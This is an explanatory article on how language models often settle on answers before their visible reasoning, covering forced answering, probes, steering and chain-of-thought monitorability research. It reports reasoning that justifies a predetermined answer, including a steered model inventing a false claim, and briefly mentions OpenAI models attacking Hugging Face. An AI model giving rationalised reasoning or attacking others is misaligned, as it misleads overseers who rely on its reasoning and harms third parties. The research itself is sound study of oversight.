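# Answers that language models form before they reason: how to read, check and correct them

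## Background: how a language model arrives at an answer

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which often improves the answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, or visible reasoning. The network often already holds the answer before it writes the first word of reasoning, even though the text reads as if the decision were still being made. A fast answer is the answer, judgement or choice that a researcher can read from the network's internal numbers before any visible reasoning, or get by making the model reply immediately.

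### One question, from prompt to answer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model first splits this text into about eleven tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. An embedding layer then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and a second vector marks the token's place in the sequence. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) describes both vectors in its account of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

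The vectors go through a stack of layers. Inside a layer, attention carries information only from earlier token positions to later ones, and a further step works on each position separately. The running vector at a position is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its own result to it. The value of that vector after a given layer is a hidden state. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model examined in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026), has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states consists of 2,560 numbers. Eleven tokens therefore produce 352 hidden states, or about 900,000 unlabeled numbers.

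One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. At the last token, "is", a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Here "8" gets the highest score, and the model writes it.

The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the output, but the researchers found it in the middle layers with a lens, a method that turns a hidden state into a ranked list of words. When they replaced the "spider" part of the hidden states with the corresponding part for "ant", the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". Across 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, so the model seems to work out the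 animal first and then the number of legs, all within one pass. The earlier effect also makes it less likely that the swaps worked only because the "spider" vector has some "8" mixed into it.

### Why written reasoning adds computation

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and steps that depend on one another have to fit into them in order. The same study gave Claude Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) * 2 + 7. In the lens readings, 21 ranked first roughly 70 percent of the way through the network, 42 somewhat later, and 49 only in the final layers. A calculation with many more steps would need more layers than the network has.

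Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this limit. They counted the longest chain of elementary operations, such as single additions and multiplications, in which each operation has to wait for the one before. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, a forward pass over T tokens allows a chain of at most

11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

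operations. With 1,024 tokens that comes to 11,522, and with 131,072 tokens, the longest input the model accepts, to 11,662. So a text 128 times as long adds about one percent to the bound. The network does far more work side by side, but hardly any more in sequence.

A model can get around this limit by writing. Each token it chooses is added to the text and starts another forward pass from the bottom layer. In an ordinary transformer, this is the only way a result from the upper layers can return to the lower ones. Attention gives a new position access to earlier positions, but each layer can use only what the layers below it produced there. A hundred written tokens thus allow a chain of up to a hundred passes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the theoretical result that the network's depth limits the number of serial computations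 when there are no written steps, and that T steps can raise the number to T. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the length adds more on problems that need many steps in order.

The gain from written reasoning may not come only from the words themselves. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, distinguishes the content of the text from the hidden states and the amount of computation, and notes that most experiments change several of these at once. On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the gain that reasoning brings.

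How much computation a model can do before it writes a token depends on its design. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reported that part of Astra sends tokens through the same block of layers several times before producing text. The machine-learning writer Raschka notes that this adds hidden computation, as extra ordinary layers would, but does not by itself suppress visible reasoning. The increase has been limited so far. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their underlying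 text prediction improves, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Findings from small models may therefore understate what a frontier model can work out in a single pass.

The words "fast" and "slow" come from the psychology of human judgement, where Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularised the contrast between quick intuition and deliberate thought. The comparison holds for language models in that the fast answer comes first and takes few passes. But the same layers with the same weights produce both the fast answer and every token of the slow one, so slow reasoning is a long chain of fast steps, not the work of separate machinery. A single pass also need not be crude or intuitive, as the spider and sum examples show. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes a test for which of a model's tasks count as automatic,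 and the result only partly matches human automaticity.

### Three things that can be ready early

The claim that a model "already has the answer" can mean that it has a guess at the next word, an answer it will give only after pages of reasoning, or an assessment of an answer already written.

Within one forward pass, a language model's early layers form a guess at the next word, which the later layers often replace. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, tracked these guesses through four older models with publicly downloadable weights. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens in English text, such as "the" and "of". By the last layer, that share had fallen to about a third. Across the models, later layers replaced roughly 60–80% of the early guesses. On multiple-choice questions, the first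 half of the network ranked the permitted options highest, and the second half selected among them. An answer letter that ranks first halfway through the network may therefore be only one of the candidates.

A model that holds an answer before it starts reasoning has done more than predict the next token, because it will write that answer many passes later. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such answers in five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four tasks with two possible answers. Their prompts ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they read the hidden state at that final colon. From it they could predict almost perfectly whether the model would call a historical statement anachronistic. The prediction was much weaker on logical deduction. Written reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on deduction,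 but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms, which suggests that the models work out more of the answer in the text when they do deduction, and so have less of one beforehand.

The model assesses its answer later still, after writing it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that Gemma 3 27B stores an estimate of its answer's quality at the line break after the answer. The model uses this estimate if it is then asked for a confidence rating. That request cannot have prompted the estimate, because it comes after the line break and tokens cannot attend to later ones.

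### Reading a hidden state, and changing it

A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict a property such as the final answer. Cox and colleagues used one of the simplest kinds. They averaged the hidden states from questions the model answered "yes", subtracted the average for "no", and scored each new hidden state by how closely its direction matched the difference.

Steering means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. The edit replaces the hidden state h with h + αw, where w is the direction and α is the strength. Any large edit can disrupt a network, so Cox and colleagues also tried random edits of the same size at right angles to w. Steering along w was more effective in every case.

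Patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the hidden state from another run. Gupta and colleagues took hidden states from a run in which the model judged whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted them at the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still replied with one of the answer letters when the insertion was at an early layer, but replied "positive" or "negative" when it was at a late layer, even though the question was not about sentiment.

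A probe alone shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. The Claude study illustrates the difference with eight short passages that never name their own language. For a Spanish passage, the lens showed the word "Spanish" whatever the task. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the word affected its answers about the language but not its writing. Han and colleagues also warn that a probe can detect a word the model is about to write rather than a choice it has made. For such reasons, Wang treats results from probes alone as suggestive and gives most weight to interventions that hold the amount of computation equal.

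Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC (sometimes shortened to AUC), the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three questions end in "yes" and get probe scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, while two end in "no" and get 0.6 and 0.2. The "yes" has the higher score in five of the six yes–no pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probes that Cox and colleagues trained reached 0.988 or more on anachronisms, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on deduction. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five scores in the example by ten would leave it at 0.83 but make them far too low to serve as probabilities, so studies of confidence also report measures such as the expected calibration error and the Brier score.

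### Why early answers matter

People who oversee AI systems read visible reasoning to find out why a model did something. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that this reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could work out how several OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. If the answer was fixed before the reasoning began, the text may justify the answer without showing how the model reached it. In one steering experiment by Cox and colleagues, pushing the model toward "yes" on a sports question led it to write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then give the answer that this false claim supported.

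Whether this is normal depends on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe on the hidden states of two large reasoning models with a separate language model that saw only the text written so far. On MMLU-Redux, a benchmark made up mainly of recall questions, the probe predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, well before the answer could be inferred from the text. The researchers call such reasoning performative. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe began near chance and improved gradually as the models wrote more. The written steps were contributing to the answer in this case, so a reader had better grounds for treating them as part of the decision.

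Stopping a model's reasoning once its answer has settled can save money for anyone who pays for tokens, because each token takes a forward pass and the later ones add little. Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning once the probe predicted the answer with high confidence, which cut the number of tokens by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

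## Asking for the answer without the reasoning

The easiest way to find a model's fast answer is to make it reply without reasoning first. Researchers call this forced answering, or early answering. It requires control over the text that the model continues but no access to hidden states, so it also works with many models that run on a provider's servers.

### The procedure

Reasoning models usually write their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, and the answer after it. The basic comparison takes three steps:

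1. Run the model normally on each question, preferably several times, and record the final answers. The most common one is the free answer.
2. Ask the same question again, but supply the beginning of the reply: the opening marker, the closing marker with nothing in between, and the first characters of the answer format. Practitioners call this prefilling. What the model writes next is the forced answer.
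3. Count how often the forced and free answers match, and compare how often each is right.

You can find out when an answer appears during reasoning by keeping only the first part of the recorded reasoning, closing the reasoning block there and forcing the model to answer. Repeating this at many points shows how the answer develops.

The method dates from the early days of visible reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight multiple-choice tasks. They sampled 100 pieces of reasoning per question, averaging about four sentences each, then cut each one off after every sentence in turn and asked for the answer. Reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on the algebra word problems in AQuA. In a companion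 test, they had a language model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. Researchers still use both tests, but the percentages are out of date because current models often write thousands of tokens before answering.

### How to ask

Models often still write out their reasoning when their thinking mode is switched off. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making six models answer directly. With its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote at least one explicit reasoning step in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended maths problems. A strict instruction to answer without reasoning raised the share of replies that gave only an answer to such problems from near zero to about 40%, averaged over the five models that allow thinking to be turned off completely. The instruction also lowered their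 accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

Prefilling the start of the answer is stricter than switching thinking off, and it lowers accuracy more. In the four models where Lei and colleagues could do it, accuracy fell from 83.9% with thinking merely switched off to 74.7% on yes/no questions, from 77.7% to 59.9% on multiple choice, and from 83.8% to 32.8% on open-ended maths. Part of the drop in maths must come from losing the written steps, which the models still produced with thinking off. The prefix itself may also have contributed, because some replies put working inside the answer box, left the box empty, or gave one answer and then corrected it, and the researchers scored only the first box. Anyone using this method should therefore read a sample of the raw replies. Leaving the answer format open does not solve the problem. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that when thinking was cut off very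 early, several models kept reasoning in the answer section, although GPT-OSS-20B did not.

The form of the question also affects whether a model answers without reasoning. Lei and colleagues rewrote numerical multiple-choice questions as yes/no questions about a proposed answer and as open-ended questions. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer 10.5% of the time in the original form, 62.5% in the yes/no form, and never in the open-ended form. A model that can answer directly when it has candidates to check may therefore be unable to produce the same answer without them.

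In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose prefixes after which the next token is the answer. For multiple choice, they asked the model to answer in a fixed format and prefilled everything up to the letter. For numerical problems, they opened an answer box and kept only problems whose answer is a single token. When the model had to choose a software tool, the prefix stopped just before the tool's name.

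With such a prefix, one forward pass gives the probability of every option. For a longer answer a, made up of the tokens a₁ to aₘ, the probabilities multiply:

P(a | x) = p(a₁ | x) · p(a₂ | x, a₁) · … · p(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

Here x is the question together with the prefill. If the provider does not return probabilities, you can sample the forced answer repeatedly and count how often each answer appears. The resulting shares are less precise, with a standard error of up to 16 percentage points for ten samples and up to 5 for 100 samples, the number that *Thought Anchors* (2025) drew after every sentence.

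### A forecasting model that mostly keeps its first answer

EF-32B, a model from the AI developer Eternis, forecasts news events. A typical question is which court will hold the first hearing of a rapper charged with a terror offence, and most prompts include several news articles. The model gives a short answer and a probability that the answer is right. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, ran the model ten times per question with reasoning and ten times with an empty reasoning block.

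The forced answer matched the most common free answer on 67% of the 302 test questions. On two sets of Al Jazeera questions, which differ from the model's training data in theme and format, the two answers matched on 64% of questions for late 2025 and 56% for early 2026. Reasoning raised accuracy on the test set by only 1.9 percentage points.

The model's stated confidence hardly depended on whether it reasoned first. Sarfati and colleagues averaged the confidence for each question and compared the two conditions with a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the questions in the same order. The correlation was 0.90 on the test set, 0.87 on the late 2025 questions and 0.78 on those from early 2026, and confidence was not generally higher or lower in either condition. A third or more of the answers did change, so stated confidence seems to depend more on the question than on the particular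 answer. Sarfati and colleagues also remark that it tracks how hard a question is.

They also read the probabilities of the forced answers in a single pass instead of sampling. These probabilities correlated with the sampled frequencies at r = 0.982 and included plausible candidates that 50 sampled runs never produced. The model therefore assigns different probabilities to several possible answers before it reasons. Reasoning made the leading candidate more probable on about two thirds of the questions.

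A match rate of 67% indicates closer agreement than it seems to, because a model that samples its words can give different answers to the same question. For EF-8B, a smaller model from the same family, Sarfati and colleagues measured what share of ten free runs gave the most common answer. The share fell from 66% to 30% as they raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more frequent. Some of the mismatches in EF-32B may also come from ordinary sampling variation. Studies that report how often forced and free answers match should also report how often the free answers match one another.

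Forecasting from articles may also suit fast answers. EF-8B was right on 86–94% of questions when the articles mentioned the correct answer, but on only 26–33% when they did not. Much of the task is apparently picking a candidate out of the prompt, which takes few sequential steps. On exam questions, by contrast, accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning allowed. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, forced answers from seven hosted reasoning models on five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly in graduate-level science and medicine. Average accuracy was 53.4% without reasoning, 65.5% with a limit of 500 tokens, 71.7% with 1,500 and 76.9% with full reasoning.

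### Following the answer through the reasoning

Datta and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning, in Qwen3 models of 4 to 30 billion parameters and in GPT-OSS-20B. Each question yields a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer without any reasoning. The last change comes just after sentence

t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ }

with t* = −1 if the answer never changes. If Tᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of sentence i, the reasoning written after the last change amounts to

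T_after = T_total − T_(t*+1)

Suppose the series is C, C, B, C, D, D, D. The answer changes three times, t* is 3, and everything after the fourth sentence counts towards T_after. The single B looks like noise, and such brief flips are common. Datta and colleagues therefore also report smoothed series, in which a new answer counts only once it has lasted for several sentences. For the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, the unsmoothed results were:

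| Task | Answer never changes | Mean number of changes | Reasoning after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 3.59 | 555 tokens (36%) |
| Numerical answer | 19.4% | 7.15 | 847 tokens (43%) |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 0.85 | 148 tokens (65%) |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 0.21 | 647 tokens (41%) |

The study's best-known figures are that the answer changes in only 32% of queries and that the model writes 760 more tokens after the last change. Both are averages over these very different tasks, and they match the smoothed series. Without smoothing, the table implies changes in about 37% of queries. The answer changed on four out of five numerical problems. It almost never changed when the model was choosing a tool, and those queries pull the average down. The token counts also seem to leave out questions on which the answer never changed, because all of the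 reasoning would count as "after" for those. If so, the 647-token figure for tool choice is based on about 23 of 1,000 questions.

The answer still often stayed the same on harder benchmarks. It never changed on 27% of problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and 39% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Accuracy on that exam was 5.2%, so most of its unchanged answers were wrong.

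A coarser version of the method suits long reasoning. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, interrupted Qwen3.5-9B every 2,048 tokens, opened an answer box after the words "The final answer is", and let the model complete it, which took about 48 tokens each time. Lorup counted an answer as fixed from the first point after which every forced answer matched the final one. On a hard set of mathematics and graduate-level questions, 54% of the reasoning came after that point, and on a broader set 64%. When Lorup instead searched the text for explicit statements such as "the answer is", only 5–11% of the tokens came after the first such statement that the model stuck to. A person reading along would therefore usually learn the answer long after forced answering could have revealed it.

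These figures depend on knowing how the reasoning ends. Lorup found that forced answers often agree for a while and then change, so a run of identical answers does not show that the model has settled on an answer. Comparing only the start with the end can miss these changes. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tested whether models take "some" to mean "some but not all". In EXAONE-Deep, 61.5% of forced answers had this reading after 128 tokens of reasoning, but 17.9% did at the end.

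*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small Qwen 2.5 models after each step of school arithmetic problems and found that the answer built up gradually and was almost never available early. But when given completed reasoning, the same models tended to repeat the answer stated in it. A forced answer taken after the text has stated the result may therefore show only that the model can copy.

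### What a match can hide

High agreement between answers given with and without reasoning can come from easy questions. If a model is right on 96% of questions both ways, as Lanham and colleagues found on the easier of their two ARC science sets, the two answers must match on at least 92%, whatever role the reasoning played. On yes/no questions, two random guesses match half the time. Reporting agreement separately for questions the model gets wrong helps, because the answers have more ways to differ there. Model size has a similar effect. On seven of the eight tasks, the 175-billion-parameter assistant changed its answer after reasoning less often than a 13-billion-parameter one, and on sums, agreement rose both with larger models and with easier problems. A high agreement rate may mean that the task is easy for the model, and is weak evidence of how it handles harder ones.

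A wrong forced answer may also reflect the interruption rather than a lack of knowledge, because few models have had much practice answering straight after an empty or broken-off block of reasoning. Wang and colleagues gave roughly the last 1,000 tokens of unfinished reasoning to Jev, a separate model that scores a list of options without writing any text. On questions where the reasoning was cut off at 1,500 tokens, Jev was correct 65.0% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the original models given the same excerpt. This shows that the question and partial reasoning can support more correct answers than the original models give when forced. The gap does not prove that those models failed to use their own reasoning, since Jev was also more accurate with no reasoning to read.

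One safeguard is to check that the finding also holds when the model replies normally. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which used prefilled answers to study how models judge sources, repeated its behavioural tests on four models with thinking on and off. In both modes, the models treated sources with impossible statistics almost the same as sources with valid ones, so the prefill did not cause the weakness.

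Missing answers can distort the comparison as well. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) used a question about going to a car wash, which models tend to get wrong by recommending walking, which would leave the car behind. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, reasoning appeared to help, and models committed to the wrong answer in 45–95% of runs, depending on the condition. But the limit had cut off 31 of the 35 runs that gave no answer. With 4,096 tokens, the benefit disappeared and the error rate was 85–100%. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) therefore compares runs with and without thinking only if both yield readable answers at similar rates.

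A model may reach the same answer by two routes, one in a single pass and one through the text, so even a clean match does not show that it ignored its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared cutting the reasoning short with inserting a mistake into it. They scored each task from 0, where the change to the reasoning never altered the answer, up towards 1. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, cutting the reasoning short scored 0.12 and inserting a mistake scored 0.21. Inserting a mistake scored higher on all eight tasks, so the text could apparently push the model away from an answer it would have given without any reasoning. The comparison is rough, because the model wrote new reasoning after each mistake, and some answers would have changed anyway.

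A match also doesn't prove that the model had the answer before the forcing prompt. As Boppana and colleagues note, the prompt adds a few forward passes, which can combine information from all the earlier text, so the model may work out the answer only when prompted.

A change of answer is also hard to interpret. *Thought Anchors* found that sentences containing calculations shift the forced answers most, but an earlier sentence, such as one that chose the method, may already have determined the calculation. Cutting the text also removes information along with reasoning steps, as *CRoS* (2026) points out. *CRoS* trained models with a reward for answers that changed when the text was cut short. These models wrote about 350 tokens per reply, compared with 1,890 under a reward for correct answers, and a smaller share of their steps was informative. Their answers may have depended more on the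 full text only because they had become closer to guesses.

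## Reading the answer from hidden states with probes

A probe uses hidden states from the model's ordinary run, so it avoids the extra forward passes that forced answering requires. But researchers need access to those states, which usually means using a model with downloadable weights, and they need enough example runs to train the probe.

### Building a probe

The work has five steps:

1. Give the model several hundred questions or more, let it reason and answer as usual, and keep the text.
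2. Label each run with the answer the model gave, whether or not it was right.
3. Choose a layer and a token position, and record the hidden state there in every run.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state.
5. Test the classifier on new questions.

The label should be the model's own answer because the aim is to predict what the model will say. A probe trained on correct answers could succeed by detecting the correct answer, even when the model goes on to give a different one. For yes/no questions with lettered options, Cox and colleagues also shuffled which option was A and which was B, and labelled each run "yes" or "no", so their probes could not succeed by detecting a preference for one letter.

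The natural place to look for a fast answer is the last token before the reasoning. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, researchers can run the model once over a finished text and record the hidden states at every position they want. The best layer is harder to predict, so they usually train one probe per layer and report the most successful. Ideally they would choose that layer using a separate set of questions, but Cox and colleagues seem to have chosen it by its score on the test questions, which would inflate the result slightly.

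Their classifier is the difference of means. In symbols, with n_yes training runs that ended in "yes" and n_no that ended in "no":

μ_yes = (1/n_yes) · Σ hᵢ over the "yes" runs

μ_no = (1/n_no) · Σ hᵢ over the "no" runs

w = μ_yes − μ_no

The score of a new hidden state h is the cosine of the angle between h and w:

s(h) = (h · w) / (‖h‖ ‖w‖)

In this invented example, each hidden state has only two numbers. Two "yes" runs have the hidden states (1, 2) and (3, 2), and two "no" runs have (−2, −2) and (0, −2). The averages are (2, 2) and (−1, −2), so their difference, w, is (3, 4), a vector of length 5. A new hidden state (4, 3) also has length 5, and its score is (4·3 + 3·4) / (5·5) = 0.96. Another, (3, −4), scores (3·3 − 4·4) / (5·5) = −0.28. The probe therefore ranks the first run as more likely to end in "yes", and AUROC depends only on this ranking. In a real network, both groups can score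 on the same side of zero, so definite predictions require a cut-off set on the training runs.

A logistic probe is the common alternative. It gives a probability directly,

p(yes | h) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and a computer adjusts w and b until the predictions fit the training labels as well as possible. It can learn to ignore numbers that vary for unrelated reasons. But it has thousands of weights to adjust, and with only a few hundred runs it can fit accidents of the training set. If there are more than two possible answers, each gets its own weights, and the highest score wins.

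### Yes-or-no questions

In the four tasks in the study by Cox and colleagues, models judged whether a sentence contains an anachronism (a man at the battle of Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone), whether a statement fits a description of the order of three objects, whether an action such as "keeping things clean" is acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each task had 500 training and 500 test questions, and every prompt included four worked examples with reasoning. The table gives the AUROC of the best probe at the final colon of the prompt. The last row gives the average change in accuracy across the five models when they reasoned before answering.

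| Model | Anachronisms | Social judgement | Sport | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |
| Gain from reasoning (points) | +1.2 | −0.2 | +9.4 | +9.7 |

On anachronisms, the probes apparently predicted the models' mistakes as well as their correct answers. Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered only 67.2% of these questions correctly after reasoning, yet its probe reached 0.988. A probe that only recognised real anachronisms would have misranked many of the questions the model got wrong.

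The benefit of reasoning was only roughly related to how poorly the probes did. Reasoning helped most on deduction, where the probes did worst, but almost as much on sport, where they did much better. Within deduction the relation was reversed, since Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and had the best probe, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the weakest. Gemma 2 2B was right about 62% of the time on two-option questions with or without reasoning, so its weak probe may mean that it was partly guessing rather than computing the answer later.

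Cox and colleagues also tested whether the models needed their reasoning. For each pairing of a model and a task, they took 50 correct replies, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and let the model complete the answer. At most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 pairings. The two exceptions were both on the sport task, where 32% changed for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 52% for Gemma 2 9B. On deduction, between 0 and 20% changed, so the models could often repeat an answer without the reasoning even though the probe had predicted it poorly. One reason may be that the test used only correct replies, which leaves out many questions on which the models were unsure. The models also had more forward passes than the probe could draw on, because the ellipsis and the words after it came later than the colon where the probe was applied.

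A model may still change an answer that a probe can read early. In a second test, the models received their own reasoning, slightly edited to support the opposite answer. They then changed 52–78% of their answers on anachronisms, where the probes had been almost perfect. These probes therefore predict what a model will answer if it reasons as usual, but give little indication of whether it would keep that answer when given an argument against it.

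Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, which, unlike these five models, had special training to reason at length. Its probe exceeded 0.9 on anachronisms but did considerably worse than the other models' probes on the remaining three tasks. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes models work out more of the answer in their written reasoning. That is plausible, but it rests on a single model, and results on a different kind of choice suggest the opposite.

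### The choice to call a tool

A reasoning model that works as an agent often has to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service or a search function. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained logistic probes to predict this choice in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. In When2Call, the larger of their two benchmarks, a tool call is correct in about 57% of cases. In the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools cannot help.

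They trained a separate probe for each of nine token positions, at roughly every fourth layer. Just before the first token of reasoning, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. For the request "play baby Shark", with a volume control as the only tool, a probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.16, and the model declined the request. For a request to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, with a salon finder available, the probability was 0.9992, and the model called the tool. Some of this success may come from easy cases, because some prompts in When2Call list no tools.

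The probes became clearly less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered and were almost perfect at the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty, perhaps as a way of checking the first choice. The dip might also come from the position being probed. The last token of the prompt plays the same role in every run, but the token 5% of the way through may be anything from a tool's name to a comma, and its hidden state may mostly represent the phrase the model is writing. The choice could then be just as settled as before, but stored at other positions.

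The early and late predictions agreed in over 80% of cases. Two unrelated predictions would agree about 51% of the time (0.57² + 0.43²) if both predicted tool calls as often as When2Call requires them. So the first choice usually stays the same after reasoning. Agreement was lower in GPT-OSS-20B, although the probes accurately predicted its choices before it started to reason. Esakkiraja and colleagues also used steering to show that the direction behind these predictions influences the choice.

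### Reading a whole stretch of reasoning

A probe for one fixed position is not much use for following an answer through thousands of tokens of reasoning. Boppana and colleagues therefore used attention probes, which combine the hidden states of all the tokens so far. The probe has a trainable vector q, called a query. Each token's weight depends on how strongly its hidden state hₜ matches the query:

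aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

The weights add up to 1, and the probe uses them to form a weighted average,

z = Σₜ aₜ hₜ

Attention pooling produces z, which an ordinary linear classifier then turns into a probability for each answer option. In another invented example, three tokens match the query with scores of 0, 0 and 2. The third token gets about 79% of the weight, and the other two share the rest. Mean pooling, a simpler method, would give each token a third. An attention probe can therefore learn to give the most weight to the few tokens that carry information about the answer.

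Boppana and colleagues trained one such probe per layer for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and for GPT-OSS 120B. They used opening segments of random length from the models' reasoning on MMLU-Redux, so that the probes would work at any point in the reasoning. The best probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the final answer with 87.98% accuracy on held-out questions. This figure is averaged over all token positions within each question and then over questions, so it is not the accuracy before reasoning begins. The best linear probe on single tokens reached 31.85%, compared with 25% for chance on four options.

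A single hidden state can still contain the answer despite this gap, since the probes of Cox and of Esakkiraja read one state at a time. But those researchers trained a new probe for each position, whereas this linear probe apparently had to use the same weights at every position. It also used training settings that Boppana and colleagues had chosen for the attention probe. Such settings matter a great deal, since the attention probe fell to about 25.5% when its learning rate was a hundred times smaller. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

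An attention probe is more flexible, which raises the opposite worry that it might solve the questions itself. As a control, Boppana and colleagues trained one on random labels, and it reached only 28.24%. This rules out some errors in the procedure, but the probe might still solve the questions itself when trained on real labels, because no probe could learn from random labels how to answer new questions. Comparing layers gives some evidence that it doesn't. In DeepSeek-R1, the answer became readable quite abruptly at about layer 20, although the earlier layers also had access to the whole question.

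### Probe, forced answer and reader compared

Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with forced answering and with a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read the text. Gemini either predicted the model's final answer or indicated that the answer was not yet clear.

Much like the probe, the forced answers were at first much more accurate than the reader on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. Boppana and colleagues measured how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning and took the difference between the probe and the reader. A value near zero means that the answer became clear inside the model and in the text at about the same pace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker. Using forced answers instead of the probe gave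 similar results.

The probe result for GPT-OSS on GPQA-Diamond is also the least reliable. Boppana and colleagues tested probes trained on MMLU-Redux on GPQA-Diamond without retraining them, and the average accuracy was 67.77% for DeepSeek-R1 but 50.74% for GPT-OSS. Further training on about 20 GPQA-Diamond questions made almost no difference.

The reader's instructions account for some of the gap on easy questions. Boppana and colleagues told the reader not to solve the question, to treat mere discussion of an option as neutral, and to withhold judgement if unsure. An observer who knew the subject could often guess a strong model's answer to an easy question before reading any reasoning. The comparison measures how early the text itself reveals the answer, which matters to people who rely on the text to learn what a model will do.

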